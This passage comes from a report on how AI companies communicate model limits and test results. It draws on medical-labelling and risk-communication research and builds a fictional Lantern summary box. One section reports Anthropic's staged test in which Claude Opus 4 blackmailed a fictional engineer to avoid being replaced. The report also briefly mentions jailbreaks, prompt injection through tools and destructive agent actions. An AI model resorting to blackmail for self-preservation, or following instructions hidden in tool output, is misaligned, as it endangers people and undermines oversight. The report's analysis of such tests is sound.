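That sentence helps only if people keep it when they copy the chart. Medicine again provides the best measurements of how often such caveats are lost. The FDA's reviewers write long assessments of each drug, but physicians mostly get their information from the shorter label or from sources that draw on it. *New Cancer Drug Approvals* (2025) compares the assessments with the labels for the 52 new cancer drugs that the FDA approved from 2019 to 2022. The reviewers had identified 213 uncertainties in the clinical trials, half of them important to the approval decision. The labels gave information on 26% of all the uncertainties and 48% of the important ones.

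The labels included about 55 uncertainties, of which about 51 were important. They left out nearly all the minor points, as a shorter document should, but also about 55 uncertainties that had mattered to the decision.

A document can also mention a limit but word it too weakly. Schwartz and Woloshin give the example of Belviq, a weight-loss drug. Similar drugs had left the market because they damaged the heart, so the FDA approved Belviq on condition that the manufacturer run a long trial to look for such harm. Physicians were told that Belviq's effect on cardiovascular disease and death "has not been established", which they could take to mean that a benefit had yet to be proven. Schwartz and Woloshin contrast this wording with a sentence that opens with the concern that Belviq might increase both disease and death.

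*Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* points out that omissions in a drug's label spread to the reference works and advertisements that draw on it. European documents also leave out important information. According to *Communication of anticancer drug benefits and related uncertainties to patients and clinicians*, European assessors could not agree whether to approve the drug atezolizumab for a type of urinary tract cancer because they had substantial doubts about how well it worked. The written information for clinicians and patients did not mention those doubts.

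AI companies' documents form a similar chain, from test records through the system card to the launch post and the news. Nobody has made the same count for these documents, so the 26% can't serve as an estimate for AI. Losses could well be greater, because a regulator has to approve a drug label but a company can write its launch post as it likes. The FDA publishes its reviews, but few physicians have time to read them, which suggests that a link to the full system card is a weak safeguard.

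Norvane can do the count on its own documents before publishing them. It would list the limits in the system card, mark those that could change a reader's decision, and check that every marked limit appears wherever a shorter document repeats the result. The release notes have to mention that the filter is off by default for programmers, but they can leave out that Norvane ran the questions only once. The limit should also be in the same sentence as the result, because a journalist may quote only one sentence.

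### The blackmail test

Journalists had plenty to quote in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025. In one group of tests, Anthropic asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails implying that the company would soon replace the model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. According to Notebookcheck, Anthropic also prompted the model to weigh the long-term consequences for its own goals, and in this "narrow setup" it resorted to blackmail 84% of the time. When it had more options, it strongly preferred ethical methods, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge.

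The headlines differed in how closely they matched the evidence. Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair*, called the test fictional in the first line under the headline, but the headline alone describes an event with a real victim. Ynetnews' *Claude Opus 4 AI tried to blackmail its creators* presented Anthropic's staff as the victims, although the engineer was a character in planted emails. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) came closest to the evidence because it described an ability, which a staged test can show.

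PC Gamer's headline gave the 84% as a share of "rollouts". A rollout here is a single run of a test, but many readers will know the word only as a product launch. PC Gamer explains in the article that the figure needs context.

Some readers also wrongly linked two facts from the same announcement. Anthropic had released Opus 4 under its Level 3 safeguards, the first time it had used them for a model. Axios explained that this was largely because of the risk from nuclear and biological weapons, but other coverage gave a more dramatic reason, the blackmail.

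Readers who know that Anthropic staged the test may make the opposite mistake and dismiss the result. The model chose blackmail in most runs under those conditions, and a company that gives an AI agent access to its email would want to know that. Anthropic's summary, quoted by Quartz, was that all the versions it tested "can be made to act inappropriately" in pursuit of self-preservation. "Can be made to" is a fair description of what the test showed, but it doesn't indicate how often the model would do this in ordinary use.

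An excerpt on software developer Willison's blog shows that Anthropic described the test conditions carefully in the text but headed the passage "Opportunistic blackmail". "Blackmail in a staged test with few alternatives" would have been a duller heading, but people copying it would have been less likely to leave out the conditions.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

Coverage of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 erred in the model's favour. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions. The model plays through a *harness*, software that connects it to the game and determines what it can remember between steps. In the first sentence of *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reports that the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

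With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. These differences affected Astra's score more than its reasoning effort setting did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than at maximum effort with the Standard harness.

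OpenAI gave the 99.9% score in the opening of its launch post without naming the harness there. Many outlets then compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its launch story did the same. The comparison exaggerated an already very large improvement. With the Standard harness for both models, the score rose eightfold, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

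OpenAI has a reasonable case for the other harness. It reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) that retaining reasoning and condensing conversations had tripled its scores. Customers who use a model with these settings get more from it than the Standard score suggests. But by the same argument, a fair comparison with Astra's 99.9% would use Sol's score with those settings switched on.

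In OpenAI's English launch post, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, an outside tester, calls Astra "the best model we've ever tested". The Japanese version replaces "we" with OpenAI, so Kamradt appears to be praising the model based on OpenAI's tests rather than ARC Prize's.

Both scores fit in a short text. Willison gave them in one sentence, and Buntz (2026) included the adapter condition in a twelve-word headline, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. OpenAI could have written "99.9% with an adapter for our models, 62.7% with the standard harness" in the opening of its post, and outlets that copied this line would have included the condition too.

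## Words, numbers and formats that non-specialists understand

Readers can misunderstand a limit even when every document repeats it accurately. When Norvane calls a risk "low", its staff may mean one case in a thousand, while a user may assume one in ten. Climate scientists have the same problem with words such as "likely", and psychologists have measured how readers interpret them.

### What readers take "very unlikely" to mean

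The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) publishes a table that gives each of its probability phrases a numerical range. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community to read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and estimate the probability that the writers had in mind in each one. Some volunteers saw only the words, some could also open the panel's table with a click, and the rest saw a numerical range next to the phrase.

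| Phrase | Panel's range | Median estimate without a range in the sentence | Median estimate with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without a numerical range in the sentence, the typical reader gave "very unlikely" the same probability as "unlikely", which was more than three times the panel's upper limit for "very unlikely". Including the range reduced the share of estimates outside the panel's limits from 53% to 41%. It also narrowed the gap between the lowest and highest values that individual readers thought "very likely" could mean, from 26 percentage points to 16.

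The separate table helped much less. When readers saw just the words, only 6% of the ranges they gave fell wholly within the panel's limits, and this rose to 14% when they could open the table. A glossary at the back of a system card would probably do no better.

Budescu and colleagues later ran a larger study, described in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (2016), which drew almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages. When the sentence included a numerical range, the share of people who interpreted "very unlikely" as the panel intended rose from 16% to 32%, and the share for "very likely" rose from 19% to 37%. Across all four phrases, the share rose from 27% to 40% (FERN, *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*), so most people still gave an estimate outside the range they had just read.

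Budescu attributes part of the problem to the panel's ranges, which are narrower and more extreme at both ends of the scale than what people ordinarily mean by the words. He recommends changing the ranges to match ordinary usage and printing a range every time a phrase appears.

Official scales also differ. "Very unlikely" means under 10% on the climate panel's scale, but 5% to 20% in the US intelligence guidelines that Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested in *Verbal probabilities*. Even people in the same profession can differ. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less. One took it to mean 8 slopes in 100, perhaps because even a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche seems high.

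"Low risk" is even harder to interpret, because risk depends on severity as well as chance. Nobody seems to have tested what readers of system cards think the phrase means. If they treat "very low" as the Illinois volunteers treated "very unlikely", many will imagine a chance of one in three, far more than a company would accept for a catastrophe. Others will assume the company means practically zero.

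Norvane can put its figure next to the word when it rates the risk of drink spiking: "Low: about 2 in 100 attempts get past our filter (range 1 to 4 in 100)." If a single number would look more precise than the evidence, as it might for the risk of a catastrophe, a laboratory could give a wide range, such as "between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000". The range would show readers how unsure the laboratory is, whereas "very low" leaves them to guess. If the laboratory can't defend even a wide range, it should state that its rating is a judgement without a numerical estimate.

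### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Companies may worry that reporting a range will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this worry is justified in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a field experiment on the BBC News website with 1,531.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. Everyone saw an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. One group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Another group read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table gives average ratings across the three topics, where a higher rating means more trust.

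| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate with a vague admission | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The vague admission reduced trust in both the number and the writers. The range had no significant effect on either, but a small loss of trust in the number was quite possible, since the 95% interval runs from a loss of 0.43 to a gain of 0.01.

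In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who catch COVID-19 need hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" slightly reduced trust in the number but not in the people who had produced it. Saying only vaguely that the number was uncertain could reduce trust in both. Kerr and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which a range for future COVID-19 deaths lowered people's trust in scientists, but in their own test with forecasts, the range had a minimal effect.

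These results suggest that Norvane should, when it can, write "6 in 1,000, and the true rate could be 2 to 13 in 1,000" instead of "there is some uncertainty about this figure". They don't show that words do more damage than numbers, because the vague admission gave no idea of the size of the uncertainty.

Readers may also need help judging how wide a range is. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved the unemployment range for some people and doubled it for others. This made no significant difference to how uncertain people thought the number was, perhaps because they had nothing to compare the range with. Norvane could add that the true rate may be more than twice the rate it measured.

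Some loss of trust is appropriate, since people should rely less on a number that could be badly wrong. If a warning doesn't reduce trust, readers may not have taken it in.

### Warnings that hardly change the reader's judgement

This seems to have happened in a German trial. Büchter, Betsch and colleagues (2020), in *Communicating Uncertainty in Written Consumer Health Information to the Public*, recruited 2,099 people and analysed responses from 1,633, after turning some away because quotas were full and excluding careless responses. They asked participants to imagine having tinnitus that several treatments had failed to help. Each person then read one of eight summaries of the research on Oroxil, an invented drug.

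The summaries contained the same figures but described the evidence differently. One said that studies "show" that Oroxil can reduce tinnitus, while the others said that studies "indicate" that it may. Six of the "indicate" versions added that nobody could yet fully judge the pros and cons. One of those six called only for more research, while the other five gave one to three reasons: few people had taken part, the manufacturer had not published all its studies, and the participants had all been exposed to loud noise at work. The table shows what readers of five versions concluded.

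| Version | "Proven to help" | "May possibly help" | "Unclear" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies show that it can help | 15% | 52% | 28% |
| Studies indicate that it may help | 11% | 51% | 29% |
| The same, with one reason for doubt (few participants) | 8% | 52% | 31% |
| With two reasons | 9% | 56% | 29% |
| With three reasons | 6% | 47% | 37% |

Replacing "show" with "indicate" made no significant difference, and neither did the choice of reason. People who read three reasons judged the drug slightly less effective than people who read two did, but not significantly less effective than people who read one did. Willingness to take Oroxil was almost identical in every group.

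The warnings may have worked a little better than these comparisons suggest. After reading the most confident version, 15% of people thought the benefit was proven, compared with 6% after reading the version with three reasons for doubt. However, Büchter and colleagues had not planned to compare those two versions, so the difference is weaker evidence.

They suggest several explanations. The warnings came at the end, in neutral language, and the story left patients with no other treatment to choose. Readers may also have confused the size of a benefit with the quality of the evidence for it. In Schwartz and Woloshin's trial of short explanations, by contrast, people learned what the uncertainty meant for them and had another drug to choose, and many more changed their choice.

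Like the Oroxil warnings, "We tested Lantern only in English" leaves readers to work out why it matters. Norvane could instead write: "If you ask in another language, we do not know how often the answer will be dangerous. Check it with a pharmacist." This should appear before or directly beside the test result.

### The Drug Facts Box and the mifepristone sheet

Schwartz and Woloshin's Drug Facts Box puts the main facts about a drug into one table. The rows vary slightly by drug, but most have a counterpart for a model like Lantern.

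| Row | What a patient learns | Counterpart for Lantern |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the drug is for | Answering questions about medicines |
| Who might take it | Which patients it suits, and who should avoid it | Which users and languages the tests covered |
| Other options | What else might help | Asking a pharmacist |
| The study | How many people took part, for how long, and what the others took | 1,000 questions, once each, in English |
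| Benefits | How people did with the drug and with a placebo, in numbers | How often Lantern gives a correct answer, compared with a web search |
| Harms | Serious and milder side effects, in the same two columns | How often it gives a dangerous answer, with the same comparison |
| Time in use | When the drug was approved, and that new side effects may emerge | The release date, and that new errors may emerge |

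The two columns matter because some people who take a placebo also get headaches. A leaflet that lists headache as a side effect in 10% of patients is alarming until readers learn that 8% got headaches without the drug. *Alternative package leaflets improve people's understanding of drug side effects* reports a randomised survey that tested alternatives to the standard leaflet, including the Drug Facts Box. Norvane can't fill in the second column yet because it never put its questions to a pharmacist or a search engine.

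In two randomised trials published in 2009, Schwartz, Woloshin and a colleague showed people real drug advertisements, and for half of them replaced the small print with a drug facts box. In one trial, 68% of people with the box picked the more effective of two heartburn drugs, compared with 31% of those with the small print. In the other, 72% of people with the box correctly stated how much a cholesterol drug reduced their risk, compared with 9% of those with the small print.

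A more recent trial helps to separate the effect of numbers from the effect of brevity. The FDA has proposed that every prescription come with a one-page information sheet, but would not require the sheet to state the drug's benefits or the size of its risks. *Public Understanding of Risk and Benefit of Mifepristone* (Krishnamurti, White and colleagues, 2025) compared three documents about mifepristone, a drug for abortion and for managing miscarriage. Each of 311 female participants in the US read one document and answered ten factual questions, seven about facts that all three documents contained and three about the size of the benefits and risks.

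| Document | Ease of reading (out of 5) | Shared facts (out of 7) | Size of benefits and risks (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's, several pages | 3.63 | 5.50 | 0.39 |
| FDA's proposed page | 4.21 | 5.40 | 0.02 |
| The same page with numbers | 4.25 | 6.34 | 2.74 |

The result in the last column is expected, since people can't report numbers they haven't seen. The other columns show that the FDA's page was easier to read than the manufacturer's document, but people learned no more of the shared facts from it. When Krishnamurti and colleagues added numbers, people also learned more of the shared facts and found the page just as easy to read.

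People who saw the numbers also rated the drug as safer and more effective. An AI model with worse figures might get lower ratings, and the company should accept that. The participants were paid volunteers who were not deciding whether to take the drug, so the effect on real patients could differ.

### Shorter documents about AI

The few studies of AI documents also support short formats. Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *Impact Assessment Card*, designed a one-page card listing an AI system's purpose, data, benefits, risks and safeguards, with a code that links to the full report. They tested it on 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the US public, using two invented supermarket systems. One identified shoppers by their faces at the checkout, and the other read number plates in the car park. Each participant used the card for one system and a full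 report for the other, and after reading each document wrote an email for or against the system.

Members of the public averaged 2.92 out of 5 for emails based on the card and 1.91 for those based on the report. They spent about a minute less on the task with the card, and 70% preferred it. Developers and compliance experts also wrote better emails with the card, so a short version may help specialists too.

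Two members of the research team graded the emails without knowing which document the writer had used. They gave high marks for specific arguments and a clear recommendation, so the grades did not measure whether the writers had understood the risks correctly or noticed what was missing. One developer found the card so simple that they suspected something had been left out, which is a healthy reaction to a one-page summary.

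According to Bogucka and colleagues, an experiment by Bracamonte and colleagues found that non-experts understood a short model card better than longer versions, but that the short card made them think the AI was slightly less trustworthy. A company might therefore be tempted to publish a longer version to gain trust, even though readers would understand it less well.

### A summary box for Lantern

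Norvane could put the following box at the top of its system card and link to it from the chat window. The box covers dangerous answers about medicines because that is the main risk Lantern's users can do something about. Drink spiking has its own entry in the full card.

| Lantern 2 and medicines | |
|---|---|
| **What to do** | Ask a pharmacist before you take or change a dose. |
| **What we tested** | We asked 1,000 questions about doses and drug interactions, in English, each in a new conversation. Pharmacists checked every answer. |
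| **What we did not test** | Other languages, long conversations and web search. We do not know how often Lantern gives dangerous answers there. |
| **Main remaining risk** | 6 of the 1,000 answers were dangerous. The true rate could be 2 to 13 in 1,000, or higher on new questions, because we used the same ones before adding our safety filter. Without the filter, 40 in 1,000 were dangerous. Apps from other companies may not use it. |
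| **What would change our judgement** | Every month, pharmacists will check 1,000 real answers. If more than 13 are dangerous, we will stop Lantern from answering questions about doses until we have fixed the problem. |

All the figures are out of 1,000, so readers can compare them without converting percentages. The limit of 13 is the top of the range in the row above, so anything higher would be worse than Norvane told people to expect. Norvane doesn't call the risk "low" in the box, so readers can judge that for themselves.

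Only the one-page format is based on research into AI documents, mainly Bogucka and colleagues' study and Bracamonte's experiment. The advice to put numbers next to words comes from climate reports, and the preference for a range over a vague admission comes from research on official statistics and COVID-19. The evidence for explaining what a limit means and for including numbers in a short document comes from medicine. These findings concern how people read unfamiliar figures, so they probably apply to AI too, but it would be better for Norvane to test its own box than to assume so.

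### A comprehension test before publication

Readers may misunderstand the box even if it uses short sentences and common words. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* warns that material can look simple and still fail to convey critical information, and recommends testing messages on their intended audience. Norvane can test the box in an online survey. Krishnamurti's participants received $10 each for 15 minutes, so paying 400 people the same amount would cost $4,000.

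The sample should resemble Lantern's users, including people without a degree and people who take medicines every day. Norvane shows the box to 200 of them and only the launch post to another 200. Comparing the groups shows how much readers learn from the box and how much they would have guessed without it. Norvane has to repeat the test for translations, at least in the most widely used languages.

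Everyone then judges eight statements as "true", "false" or "can't tell from what I read". Readers of the box have enough information to judge half the statements true or false, but not the other half, as in Xuan and colleagues' experiment.

| Statement | Right answer for readers of the box |
|---|---|
| Some of Lantern's answers in the test were dangerous. | True |
| With the filter on, about 6 in every 100 answers were dangerous. | False |
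| Norvane tested Lantern's answers about medicines with web search on. | False |
| Every app that uses Lantern has the safety filter. | False |
| Lantern 2 gives fewer dangerous answers than Lantern 1. | Can't tell |
| Lantern makes fewer dangerous mistakes than a pharmacist. | Can't tell |
| A government agency has checked these results. | Can't tell |
| Lantern's answers in Portuguese are as safe as those in English. | Can't tell |

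The 80% pass mark proposed here is a judgement, because there seems to be no established mark for a test like this. At least 80% of the box's readers should answer correctly on each of the four statements that it settles. In the mifepristone trial, people who read the page with numbers got 91% of the shared facts right on average, while readers of the FDA's version got 77%. A mark of 80% is therefore achievable, and on those averages only the page with numbers would have met it. With 200 readers, a score of exactly 80% has a 95% interval of about 74% to 85%.

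The other four statements need a different pass mark, because at most 39% of Xuan's participants recognised that they could not infer an answer. Norvane could require that at least 60% of readers choose "can't tell" for each statement and that no more than 20% choose "true". All four statements are reassuring, so a reader who wrongly accepts one may rely on Lantern too much, while a reader who wrongly rejects one will probably just ask a pharmacist.

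Norvane should set these marks before it sees any results. For example, if 35% of readers believe a government agency checked the test, the box fails. Norvane then adds "No government agency has checked these results" and tests the new version on people who haven't seen the old one.

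## Release notes, model documentation and FAQs for developers and users

A summary box describes Lantern as Norvane runs it, but many people will use the model inside another company's product. Suppose Tessel, a pharmacy chain, builds an assistant for Portuguese-speaking parents on Lantern. Tessel writes its own *system prompt* (instructions given to the model before each conversation) and connects the model to its stock database. It doesn't switch the filter on, because nobody told it that the filter is off by default. Few of Norvane's test conditions then apply to Tessel's assistant.

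### Which results survive integration

If a test showed that Lantern can explain how to drug someone, Tessel should assume that its own assistant can too, unless a safeguard stops it. The failure rates measured in testing are less likely to apply to the assistant, because they depend on the questions, settings and safeguards used. Results that found no problem are the least likely to apply. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) warns that *fine-tuning*, further training on a developer's own examples, could bring out behaviour that OpenAI's tests did not.

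The same card shows how much can depend on safeguards. On OpenAI's hardest set of biology prompts, the model's training alone prevented a harmful answer 48.1% of the time. With automated monitors added, the figure was 92.3%. OpenAI designed the prompts to be highly adversarial, so neither figure describes ordinary use, but the lower one is the relevant figure for a developer whose product runs without the monitors.

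GPT-5.5 Instant gave acceptable replies to 80.6% of difficult prompts involving sexual content, significantly fewer than the 85.7% for GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI tested both models without system-level safeguards. In production, it adds a filter, along with further protections for users it believes are under 18. The system card doesn't specify whether the filter and these protections also cover other companies' apps, so a developer with teenage users would have to ask OpenAI.

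| What the developer changes | Why the old result may not hold | Test to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | New instructions can weaken refusals or remove warnings | The full question set and known jailbreaks, with the final prompt in place |
| Filters and monitors | The published rate depends on them | The same questions, with the safeguards exactly as customers will get them |
| Tools and data | The model may trust wrong records or obey instructions hidden in them | Questions that need the tool, including some where it returns false or malicious text |
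| Fine-tuning | Training can undo refusals as well as add skills | All safety tests, including those for dangerous abilities that the provider did not find |
| Language | The provider may have measured nothing in it | New questions by native speakers, graded by experts who speak the language |
| User group | Other people ask differently, and the same error may hurt them more | Questions from people like the intended users, such as parents asking about children's doses |
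| Length of conversation | Errors can build up over many turns | Whole simulated conversations, with every reply graded |
| Model version or settings | The provider may have tested something else | A fixed set of questions, every time either changes |

The table follows from how the tests work and from warnings like OpenAI's. How much each change matters will vary by product, and Tessel can find out only by testing.

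Tessel may not learn much from a small test. If it asks 200 questions in Portuguese and finds no dangerous answers, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5% by the rule of three, more than double the 0.6% that Norvane measured in English with the filter on. Tessel would need about 500 answers without a failure to bring that upper limit down to 0.6%. It should also test the finished product, because a prompt and a tool that cause no trouble separately may cause trouble together.

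Developers may not notice when the model their app uses changes. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-5.5 Instant* (2026), offers the model to developers as "chat-latest", which doesn't identify a version. If "chat-latest" always points to the newest model, as the name suggests, an app can start running on a model that its developer has never tested. Release notes for developers should therefore give a fixed name for each version, the date when the old one will stop being available and every test on which the new one did worse.

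### What EU law requires providers to pass on

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of *general-purpose models*, which can be used in many kinds of product, to give companies that build on them enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. Annex XII lists the minimum information, including the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system it can be built into, the rules for acceptable use and how it connects to other software. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model poses what the Act calls a systemic risk.

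Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The Code's *Model Documentation Form* has tick boxes showing whether each item goes to the EU's AI Office, to national authorities or to downstream developers. Developers receive the names of the model's versions, its licence, its intended uses, its maximum input size, and the types and sources of its training data. The provider's methods for finding bias in that data go only to the authorities, and only on request.

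The form has no entry for test results, error rates or known failures. Its entry on uses lets a provider list either intended uses or restricted ones, so a developer may not get both. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies that sign the Code should keep the documentation current and provide it to downstream developers within 14 days, and the Code encourages them to publish it.

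Norvane could complete every entry in the form without telling Tessel that the medicines test was only in English or that the filter is off by default. Since Article 53 mentions limitations, Norvane arguably has to tell Tessel more than the form requires. Providers of the most capable models also write a safety report, but they send it to the AI Office.

A developer that modifies a model heavily enough can become the provider of the modified version. Under the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, it then has to document only the modification. Anyone who builds on the modified version will need the documentation for both the original model and the modification.

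The Act requires more for high-risk systems such as job-screening tools. Article 13 requires the provider to supply *instructions for use*. These must include the level of accuracy the provider tested for, the foreseeable circumstances that could affect it and the known risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The EU has postponed these duties, which now apply to screening systems from December 2027. A company that builds a screening tool on Lantern will then have to give its customers accuracy figures that are not in the Model Documentation Form, so it will need to run the tests itself.

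### What practitioners said they needed

Even a complete document may not help the people who use it. For *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) interviewed 10 experts, and 20 analysts who used machine learning at work but had no formal training in it. The analysts first read a standard card for a small model that labels sentences as positive or negative. Almost half of them could not correctly explain what the model did, and one mistook the training data for the model.

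The analysts had trouble partly because they had to combine two cards, one for the original model and one for its fine-tuned version. Readers of Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro have a similar task because it relies partly on an older card. One of the analysts would lose patience after 30 to 40 seconds of searching. Another agreed that unintended uses were important, but asked how they would know which uses were unintended.

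The researchers then demonstrated an interactive card that let people type in their own sentences, compare results for different groups and see a warning when a group was very small. Eighteen of the 20 found it easier to read and understand, and 15 said they would use something like it in their daily work. The comparison favoured the new card, because its designers demonstrated it and everyone saw it second. But many of the improvements, such as plainer language, definitions and a prominent statement of the model's purpose, would also work in an ordinary document.

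Anyone can type a question into a chat model, so an interactive card would add less today than it did in 2022. Norvane would help Tessel more by sharing its 1,000 questions and the pharmacists' grading rules, which Tessel could translate and use to rerun the test. Norvane would then need new questions for its next test, because shared ones can end up in training data.

Companies that buy child-safety tools often have no model card for them, according to *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026). Some tools for finding new images of child abuse are trained on confirmed abuse images. Others combine a nudity detector with an age estimator, and can miss an image if the child's face is hidden or the nudity is not explicit. A buyer typically can't find out which method a tool uses, how often it misses AI-generated images, or whether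 it works as well on video as on photographs.

Without these facts, buyers set the tool's sensitivity wrongly, send the wrong cases to human reviewers or abandon the tool. If they knew which images the tool handles poorly, they could have people check those images. François and colleagues want vendors to report error rates by type of image and by the child's age, gender, skin tone and region. They blame the lack of documentation partly on weak competition, since fewer than five commercial products detect new abuse images.

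They base much of this on their own experience and give no count of abandoned tools, and Mitchell is defending a format she helped invent. Still, they ask for the same information Tessel needs from Norvane. A public list of what a detector misses could help offenders, so vendors could publish overall error rates and give the details only to vetted buyers.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tell users

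In the launch announcement, OpenAI told ChatGPT users that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims (false statements the model makes up) than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts about subjects such as medicine and law. The system card supports the claim of a large improvement. But the announcement doesn't give the starting rate, so the rate could have fallen from 20% to under 10% or from 2% to under 1%. OpenAI says in the card that it chose prompts likely to cause errors and that the results don't reflect average use.

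Shorter release documents tend to leave out more information. Thurrott's *OpenAI Starts Rolling Out New GPT-5.5 Instant Model and Memory Sources* quotes release notes that describe the model as "more factually reliable", but the quoted passage gives no figure. The announcement omits the model's lower scores on sexual content and on gore, where acceptable replies fell from 86.7% to 70.3%. It also doesn't mention that this was the first Instant model OpenAI treated as High risk in biology and cybersecurity. Most users can judge an answer without this information, but a parent might want to know about the lower gore score.

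In one example from the announcement, a user asks the new model to check some algebra. The model begins "Yes - this is correct" and finds the mistake only several lines later. OpenAI presents this as better than the old model's answer, which never reaches the right solution. It is better, but a student who stops reading after the first line will submit the incorrect algebra.

The card has problems too. On page 10, OpenAI writes that evaluations indicate the model has no plausible chance of reaching the High level in AI self-improvement. On page 18, it writes that it did not run the self-improvement tests, because the model is less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. Perhaps "evaluations" on page 10 means tests of general ability, but a reader would expect it to mean tests of self-improvement.

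Most of the limits described in OpenAI's help page *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* are limits on use. Subscribers to two of the cheaper plans can send 160 messages every three hours, after which ChatGPT switches them to a "mini" version. ChatGPT can also pass a hard question from Instant to Thinking. A user may therefore get answers from three models in one afternoon, but the page doesn't describe how their accuracy differs.

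A second help page, OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, lists kinds of error, such as invented quotations, and advises users to verify important information. It doesn't give error rates or name a model. OpenAI's *A family guide to help teens use AI responsibly* is more practical. It warns that ChatGPT can misread or misquote even the sources it provides, and that errors are more likely when a question is ambiguous or depends on recent information.

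Anthropic also has a general page, *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What’s going on?*, which warns that Claude can "occasionally" be wrong and advises users to scrutinise high-stakes advice. A more specific page, *Claude is producing links that don’t work* (2026), explains that Claude may claim to have sent an email when it has no access to email, a claim users can check immediately. The general page covers only what Claude writes, so people who give Claude access to their files won't learn there about the reckless or destructive actions that Anthropic describes in its card for Fable 5.

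Google's standing notice in the product, quoted in BGR's *3 Uncomfortable Truths About Using Google Gemini*, is "Gemini can make mistakes, so double-check it." Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* tells people not to rely on Gemini for medical, legal or financial advice. Google's *Gemini Apps FAQ*, which suggests talking to a trusted adult and so is apparently written for teenagers, has the firmest wording. It says Gemini "will make mistakes", which is more accurate than "can" for a product with so many users.

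### Whether standing notices change reliance

Such notices will probably remain for a long time. Free Press Journal's *Use ChatGPT as second opinion, not primary source* reports that Nick Turley, then head of ChatGPT, promised in 2025 to keep advising users to double-check until the product was "provably more reliable than a human expert across all domains". The same article puts GPT-5's share of wrong answers at about 10%. Under Turley's rule, the notice would stay the same even if that share fell to 0.1%, so users can't judge from it how reliable the current version is.

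The best experiment here on whether a disclaimer changes behaviour had mixed results. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked 400 people to answer two hard logic questions and to count the beans or sweets in two photographs of jars. People answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that could be right or wrong, and then answered again for a possible bonus. Some saw the advice unchanged, while others saw it with a disclaimer, with uncertain words highlighted, or without a direct answer.

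These changes made people less likely to follow bad advice, but generally also less likely to follow good advice. Only the disclaimer helped people judge which advice to follow, and only on the logic questions. For questions about drug doses, a warning that makes people doubt good and bad answers alike may still be worthwhile, because someone who ignores a correct answer can ask a pharmacist. But each person in the experiment answered just four questions, while a ChatGPT user may see the same notice thousands of times and stop paying attention to it.

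Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, asked 52 people to rate short pieces of advice with a disclaimer in various positions or with none. The disclaimer's position did not significantly affect how much people said it had influenced them. But people who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for the most influential version, so these ratings are weak evidence. One participant said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits and therefore more trustworthy. That is only one comment, but Norvane could check whether its users react the same way. Microsoft, commenting on Gemini's notice in *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do*, also warns that attempts to reduce over-reliance can backfire, and recommends testing them with a product's actual users.

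Changing the answer itself may help more. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people. Explanations in general made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but people relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

Norvane could therefore show sources beside answers about medicines and replace its permanent notice with one that fits the conversation. Someone who asks about a dose in Portuguese would see: "We have not tested answers about medicines in Portuguese. Ask a pharmacist before you take this." None of these studies compared a notice like this with a permanent one, so Norvane would have to test it.

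### A six-question FAQ for Lantern

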